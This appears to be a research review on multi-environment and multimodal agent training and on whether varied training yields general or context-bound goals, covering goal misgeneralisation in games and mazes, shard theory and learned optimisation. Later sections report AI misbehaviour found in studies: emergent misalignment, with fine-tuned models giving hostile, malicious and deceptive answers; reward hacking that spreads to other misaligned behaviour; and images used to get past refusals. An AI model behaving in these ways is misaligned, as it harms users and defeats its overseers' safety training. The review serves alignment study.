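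Much of the difficulty with images came from reading them. Adding a written description of each image raised the untrained model's success on unfamiliar single-step puzzles from 13.8 to 30.6 percent. The team then began training with these descriptions and gradually removed them. An agent that succeeds more often early in training receives more rewards to learn from. With the selected environments, this method raised scores on unfamiliar puzzles from 21.0 to 22.1 for single-step tasks and from 12.2 to 16.8 for multi-step tasks.

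### Combining specialists

A developer can also avoid early interference by training a separate specialist for each environment and combining them afterwards. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *SEAgent* with agents that operate computer programs by looking at the screen. They started from UI-TARS, a 7-billion-parameter model, and used five programs as environments, including a code editor, an image editor and a word processor. One AI model proposed increasingly difficult tasks, and another judged each step the agent took.

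They first trained one specialist per program with reinforcement learning. They then trained a single new model to imitate 3,500 successful attempts by the specialists, a process called distillation. Finally, they trained this generalist with reinforcement learning on all five programs.

| Training | Average success |
|---|---|
| Original model | 11.3% |
| Five separate specialists | 32.2% |
| One model, reinforcement learning on all programs | 30.6% |
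| One model, imitation only | 27.9% |
| One model, imitation and then reinforcement learning | 34.5% |

The final generalist did better than the specialists on all five programs. Distillation alone does not explain this, because the model trained only by imitation did worse than the one trained directly on all programs. The distilled model seems to have been a better starting point for the last round of reinforcement learning. The full method also used much more training than the direct one, because it included training all five specialists, so a longer direct run might have closed some of the 3.9-point gap.

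Training the skills one after another is simpler, but the model may forget the earlier ones. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), Chang, Cheng and colleagues trained a text-only agent in eight stages, from imitation through reasoning and coding to using tools and searching the web. Most scores from earlier stages held or improved by the end, but several fell by up to 3.3 points from their earlier best, including software repair (67.8 to 65.6 percent), one search test (54.0 to 51.4) and one mathematics competition (90.0 to 86.7). This is far less forgetting than staged training caused in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*. One likely reason is that every stage of Rufus-Air used text and started from a model that already had broad abilities.

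### When a generalist gains

An agent gains most from other agents' data when its own data are poor and the others have similar bodies or tasks. When its own data are good, joint training usually matches separate training at best, as with the 16 robots trained on expert recordings. Equal performance can still be worthwhile, because the developer then needs only one network.

A single model trained on several robots can need broad pretraining to perform about as well as models trained for each robot separately. In *Being-H0.5*, a single model trained on five robots came close to the separate models, and sometimes did better where the tasks had steps in common. Without pretraining on human video, robot data and images with text, the separate models still learned their tasks, but the single model fell well behind them. The data for the five robots were the same in both cases, so the difference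 came from the pretraining.

Robots with different bodies also need a common action format or matched demonstrations before one can learn movements from another. Agents that learn by trial and error need enough practice in each environment, and enough early success there to receive rewards. Adding environments helps only up to a point, which was 40 to 60 environments in Zhu and colleagues' experiments.

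## Whether varied training produces general goals

A robot can learn to stack blocks from another robot's recordings, but this skill doesn't determine what the robot will use it for. Varied training might also give an agent goals that hold across tasks and modalities, or it might leave the agent with different goals in different settings. The difference matters for safety because, as Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an incompetent agent can only cause accidents, whereas an agent that capably pursues the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach very bad outcomes.

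### Capabilities and goals

A capability is something an agent can bring about, and a goal is an outcome it acts to bring about. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) attributes a goal to a network that consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to a favoured set of outcomes.

A system can behave usefully without meeting this definition. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so. They therefore distinguish the objective a system's behaviour appears to serve from the objective it uses in an internal search. A system that does no searching has only the first kind of objective.

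In another of their examples, an agent earns a reward for reaching a door in a maze, and every door in training happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn the same reward. Only a maze with blue doors and other red objects can distinguish the two goals.

The same test could use two modalities, with some mazes shown as pictures and others described in words. An agent with a general goal of reaching doors would head for the blue door in both, and find another route if its usual one were blocked. If it went to doors in the pictures and to red objects in the descriptions, it would have two separate dispositions. If it wandered aimlessly through the described mazes, it would lack a capability, and the test would not measure its goal there.

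Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent acts competently in a new situation but towards a goal other than the intended one. Their formal definition requires a low reward in the new environment and, on average:

p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

Here τ is the agent's sequence of states and actions. The left side is the probability of that sequence if some goal drives the behaviour, averaged over many possible goals. The right side is its probability under policies chosen without regard to any goal. Several goals may fit the same sequence, so the test can show that behaviour is goal-directed without identifying the goal.

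### Why varied tasks might favour one general goal

Hubinger and colleagues argue that varied tasks favour networks that search for good actions over networks that store separate habits for each situation. They measure both the work of training and the work of searching in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining options. If there are N kinds of situation, each needing its own habits, the total work that goes into behaviour in each is:

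(P − f(x)) / N + x

P is the total work that training does, x is the amount of searching the network does for itself, and f(x) is the training needed to build a network that can search that much. Training for habits must be divided among all N situations, but the network applies its whole search to the current one. The table uses invented values, with P = 10,000 and f(x) = x².

| Kinds of situation | Total with habits only | Best amount of search | Total with that search |
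|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 5 | 1,002.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 100 |

They also argue that training tends to favour simple solutions, and a search process can be simpler than the behaviour it produces. Listing every turn in a long maze takes many words, but a method for solving any maze is short. A network might therefore learn the general method even if it trained on only one maze.

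Research showing positive transfer weakens the first argument, because the formula assumes that habits for one situation are useless in all others. If each habit worked in ten situations, 1,000 kinds of situation would count as only 100, and the best amount of search would fall from 100 to 50.

The formula also assumes that a search process takes the same effort to build however many situations it must handle. But abilities do not always carry over to a new format. Sun and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B could solve most arithmetic problems as text but failed on most of them as images until it had further training. A model could likewise learn a search process from text and not use it on images.

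Even a general search process does not imply a general goal. A route planner, for example, uses the same method for any destination a user enters. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that they assume search leads to coherent objectives, and that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for such objectives.

Ngo and colleagues argue more directly that training produces general goals. They call a goal broadly scoped if it applies to long periods, large scales, many kinds of task or unprecedented situations. Their main example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English but which also followed them in French. This suggests that the model had learned some representation of obedience that did not depend on the language. "Follow instructions" may also be simpler to represent than "follow instructions in English", so a preference for simple solutions would favour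 the broader goal.

However, English and French are both text, and a language model can learn during pretraining how they correspond. Vision and language models agree on broad categories but much less on details. A goal such as reaching doors, which depends on a broad category, should therefore carry over to pictures more easily than one that depends on fine distinctions.

A broad goal may also differ from the intended one. Ngo and colleagues expect training to produce goals that consistently correlate with reward. Varied tasks break many accidental links, such as the one between doors and the colour red, but some links hold across tasks. For example, many real tasks require resources, so varied training could reinforce acquiring resources as a goal in itself, which would be general but unintended.

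### Why separate dispositions might form instead

According to shard theory, a research programme started by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, rewards build many separate influences on behaviour, called "shards". Each shard becomes active in situations like those in which it earned rewards. A baby who has enjoyed juice might reach for juice whenever it sees a juice bottle, and have other dispositions towards toys and adults. By analogy, a network trained on text, pictures and robot control could have different aims in each.

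Interference could contribute to this separation. When two tasks push the same weights in opposite directions, training can lower the loss by using different weights for each, and those weights could then hold different dispositions. The evidence is mixed. Ge and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL could do without most of its vision-exclusive experts, while the experts that mattered most served both text and images. The dispositions that shape its answers therefore probably depend at least partly on shared weights. But shared weights do not ensure that learning carries over from one task to another, since the models that learned to recognise yellow objects still could not draw them.

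Shard theory is hard to test because it lacks a precise definition of a shard and a method for finding one in a network. It also allows that an agent could start with many separate dispositions and end up with a few general goals. Its proponents expect that dispositions that plan ahead will steer the agent away from situations that would activate competing ones. The competing dispositions would then receive fewer rewards and lose influence.

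### Goal misgeneralisation in games and mazes

Langosco and colleagues were the first to demonstrate goal misgeneralisation experimentally. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

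The agent missed the coin less often than an agent that could not see it would have, so it probably had a weak tendency to approach the coin as well as a strong tendency to move right.

An agent can also learn to pursue something that is useful only as a means to the reward. In one game, an agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest required a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although it had no use for the extra keys.

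All these games generate new levels automatically, so the agents had already trained on varied levels. That variety taught them to handle unfamiliar obstacles, but the coin was still always at the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the CoinRun experiment and finds that placing the coin anywhere in the last 20 percent of the level was enough for the agent to pursue it wherever it was.

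Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, then varied the training by enlarging the region where the cheese could appear. The agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

These results suggest that adding a modality helps an agent learn the intended goal only if the new data distinguish that goal from others the agent could learn instead. If the coin is at the end of every level in both pictures and written descriptions, training on both still doesn't distinguish reaching the coin from reaching the end of the level. A more informative experiment would vary the coin's position only in the written descriptions, then test the agent on pictures with the coin in new places. If the agent pursued the coin there, the correction would have transferred from text to pictures. None of the experiments described here tested this.

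Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of these maze agents, which had been trained with the cheese somewhere in the top right 5 by 5 squares. In new mazes, it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers tried to predict its choice in about 5,000 mazes using the distance from the corner to the cheese, the number of steps from the decision point to the cheese, and the straight-line distance between those last two points. Their predictions were 82.4 percent accurate, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing that it would go to the cheese.

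The researchers conclude that the agent has several goals that depend on context. One fixed trade-off between the cheese and the corner could also make its choices depend on distance. But straight-line distance still affected its choices after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. It would not affect an agent that simply weighed the length of each route, so seeing the cheese nearby seems to trigger the approach.

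Mini and colleagues also found that 11 of the 128 channels in one layer tracked the position of the cheese. They replaced the activations in those channels with activations from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere. This changed the agent's most likely move at the decision point in 40 percent of 200 mazes, compared with 11 percent when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Changing one of 32,768 activations often sent the agent to a different part of the maze.

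The same kind of intervention could show whether an agent has the same goal in two modalities. If one internal change redirected the agent both when it saw a maze and when it read a description of it, the agent would be using the same representation of the target in both cases.

### Predicting goals from the training history

Large models usually train in several stages, each with its own objective. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how earlier stages affect later behaviour. They trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on one object and 96 trained on two, one after the other. They then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, which included colours and shapes it had never encountered, using 100 mazes per pair.

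The agents' choices were fairly coherent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and predicted that the agent would choose the object with the higher score. They fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs. In the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, the scores predicted the more frequent choice 89.7 percent of the time.

Several features of training predicted what an agent would pursue:

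- Some features of the training object affected later choices more than others. Shape usually mattered more than colour, crosses had the strongest effect, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest.
- An agent that had trained on a feature only in the first stage still tended to pursue objects with that feature after the second.
- A feature that appeared in both stages became stronger and limited how much the agent learned about the other feature of the second object.
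- Agents that had trained on more different features pursued more kinds of object.

Some agents preferred colour to shape. An agent trained on red diamonds mainly pursued red objects, and one of Langosco and colleagues' agents, trained to find a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time. Which feature becomes the goal may therefore depend on how noticeable it is to the network, and a colour that stands out in a picture may not stand out in a written description.

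Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model in which every feature has a learned weight. The weights, *w*, change with each training stage:

*w*_new = *w*_old + [(1/τ − φ · S*w*_old) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

The vector φ lists the features of the training object, and φ · S*w* is the object's value to the agent. The matrix S describes how easily the agent learns each feature and which features it confuses, and 1/τ is the value that the training object reaches. In the simplest case, where the agent learns all features equally well, never confuses them and stops when the object's value is 1, each stage divides whatever value is missing equally between the object's two features. Starting from zero, this gives:

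| Training | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the second row, the weight for diamonds persists, the weight for red increases, and the weight for crosses gains only half of what it would have gained alone. In the last row, a blue cross, which the agent never trained on, has a value of 1, as high as either training object. Varied training has widened the range of objects the agent pursues, but the agent is drawn to a sum of separate features rather than pursuing a single general goal.

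The full model has 57 fitted constants. Brown and Young tested it on 298 agents, including some trained with a second object that earned no reward. They compared the predicted and actual choices using a loss, where lower is better.

| Basis of the prediction | All agents | Two-stage agents, after fitting only to one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full training history | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Both stages, ignoring their order | 0.153 | 0.202 |
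| Last stage only | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| No information | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Earlier training clearly matters, but knowing its order improves the predictions only slightly overall. The evidence comes from one type of network in simple mazes, with a single training run per agent and images as the only input. A language model has many concepts before it learns from rewards, so its goals may not break down into features as neatly.

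### Harmful behaviour that spreads from narrow training

Language models provide evidence that a disposition can spread far beyond the data that created it. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (Gulati and Raval, 2026) describes the best-known case, called emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. Models fine-tuned only to write insecure code expressed hostility towards humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in unrelated conversations.

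Reward hacking, or earning a high reward by exploiting flaws in how the reward is defined, can spread in a similar way. Gulati and Raval cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which reward hacking on seemingly harmless tasks led to other misaligned behaviour. Agents trained in many environments may find many such flaws. Ngo and colleagues expect similar flaws across many tasks to reinforce a misaligned goal, so adding environments would not necessarily help.

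Emergent misalignment also varies in strength between test questions, as Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They could predict how well aligned a model's answers would be after harmful tuning from its activations on the same questions before tuning. When training prompts and test questions had more similar activations, tuning also tended to change those activations in more similar ways. A disposition may therefore spread most to situations that the model already represents similarly to those in training. If this holds across modalities, a harmful disposition learned from images should affect answers to text questions that the model represents similarly to those images.

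Gulati and Raval used Google's Gemma3-4B, a model that accepts text and images, to test whether misalignment spreads between modalities. They fine-tuned it on 1,500 examples in which questions about photographs of faces received racist answers. They tested it on 150 general text questions and 250 ordinary questions about photographs. Another AI model rated the answers from 0 (harmless) to 100, and the researchers kept the worst of three answers to each question.

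They fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that adds a small adapter to each weight matrix. An adapter is the product of two thin matrices, and its rank is the size of the dimension they share. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, an adapter of rank 8 has 16,000 trainable numbers and one of rank 128 has 256,000.

| Adapter rank | Misalignment on text questions | Misalignment on image questions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2 | 39.1 |
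| 128 | 41.2 | 70.7 |

Before tuning, the model scored 1.4 on image questions. Harmful behaviour learned from images spread to text, but only with larger adapters. Gulati and Raval used the same learning rate and amount of training for every adapter rank, so the larger adapters may simply have learned the harmful examples better.

They conclude that text-only safety tests can underestimate misalignment. This seems right for a model tuned on images, but the experiment does not show that image questions bring out more misalignment in general. The harmful training examples all contained images, so the image test resembled the training data more than the text test did. The two tests also used different questions. A fairer comparison would tune one model on text and another on images, then give both models the same questions in each format.

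Even a small proportion of harmful data had a large effect. When 10 percent of the training examples were harmful, the score on image questions was 39.1. The paper reports the same score and margin of error for the rank-8 adapter trained entirely on harmful data, so one of the two figures may be a mistake.

Gulati and Raval also report that ten directions account for 60 to 70 percent of the variation in the tuned model's activations, and conclude that the misalignment occupies a small part of its internal space. But they didn't analyse how tuning changed the activations, and the original model's activations might be equally concentrated. Further tuning on harmless answers reduced the misalignment more than subtracting a harmful direction from the activations, but neither removed it completely.

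Emergent misalignment shows that narrow training can change behaviour across many topics, and at least partly across modalities, but it is weaker evidence for a general goal. A model that gives harmful answers to hundreds of unrelated questions may have a general tendency to do so without selecting the answers to bring about any particular outcome. To show a goal, a model would have to take different actions in different tasks that all led to the same result.

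### Value judgements and refusals on image input

Other dispositions weaken or change when the format changes. Wang, Leiter and colleagues (2026), in *ValueGround*, tested whether models could predict people's values equally well when the possible answers were shown as pictures instead of text. They took 224 questions from the World Values Survey, such as whether having children is a duty to society, and made pairs of pictures showing opposing answers. Six models had to choose the answer closer to the average response in each of 13 countries. The models chose correctly 72.8 percent of the time with text answers and 62.6 percent with pictures. Guessing would give 50 percent, so they lost almost half of their advantage over chance.

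Wang and colleagues then checked whether the models could match the pictures to the written answers. Where a model did this correctly, its average accuracy was still only 64.9 percent with pictures, compared with 72.6 percent with text. The gap ranged from about 2 points for GPT-5.4 mini to 11 points for Mistral's model. Misreading the pictures might explain some of the gap, because the matching test supplied the written answers and the main test did not. A model may match a picture to "agree" when given that option, but interpret the picture differently without it.

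The test measures knowledge of other people's values rather than a model's own goals, so its results are more like the factual inconsistencies between formats described earlier than a change in values. They still matter for an agent meant to act on people's values, because its judgement of what they would approve of could depend on whether it reads about a situation or sees it.

Refusals are closer to a model's own dispositions. Lee and colleagues found that three open models gave more harmful replies when a request was in an image, which shows that refusals learned in training do not fully carry over to images. Gulati and Raval review other studies in which specially altered images bypassed safety checks more often than text-only attacks. They attribute this partly to a shortage of good safety training data that combines text and images.

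A model that complies with a harmful request in an image may have failed to recognise the harm, or may have recognised it and complied anyway. Asking the model to transcribe the request and classify it as harmful or harmless would help to separate these explanations. If it classified the request correctly but still complied, its tendency to refuse would be tied to text. If it classified the request incorrectly, the failure would be one of competence.

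### Why shared competence does not settle the question

An agent's choice depends on both what it expects to happen and what it favours. In a simple model, it chooses the action *a* with the highest value of:

Σ p(*o* | *a*, *c*) × v(*o*, *c*)

The sum runs over possible outcomes *o*, and *c* is the context, including the modality of the input. The function p predicts the outcomes of actions, so it represents competence, while v represents goals. Competence is shared if p is accurate in every modality, and a goal is general if v stays the same across contexts, but neither condition implies the other.

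A warehouse robot might use the same accurate map for text and picture orders, but try to deliver the right parcel only when the order is text, and just fill an empty shelf when it is a picture. Its competence is shared across modalities, but its goals are separate. Another robot might try to deliver the right parcel in both cases but often misread labels in pictures, so it has a shared goal without shared competence.

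Training scores cannot distinguish between goals that lead to the same actions. The CoinRun agent that moved right earned as much reward in training as one that pursued the coin would have. Any improvement from adding text or video would look the same for both agents, so even a perfect measurement of transfer would not show which goal an agent had learned.

Shared representations may still make shared goals more likely. If a network represents doors the same way in pictures and text, a tendency to reach doors could apply to both without further training, much as InstructGPT's instruction-following extended to French. But training could instead tie the tendency to a feature found in only one format, such as the colour of the doors in the pictures.

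If an agent has a general goal, shared competence increases that goal's effects. Ngo and colleagues consider an agent that plans with two learned models, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that predicts how much reward those results will bring. If the reward model is wrong, improving the model that predicts results makes the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal. Training on more modalities could improve those predictions without correcting the goal.
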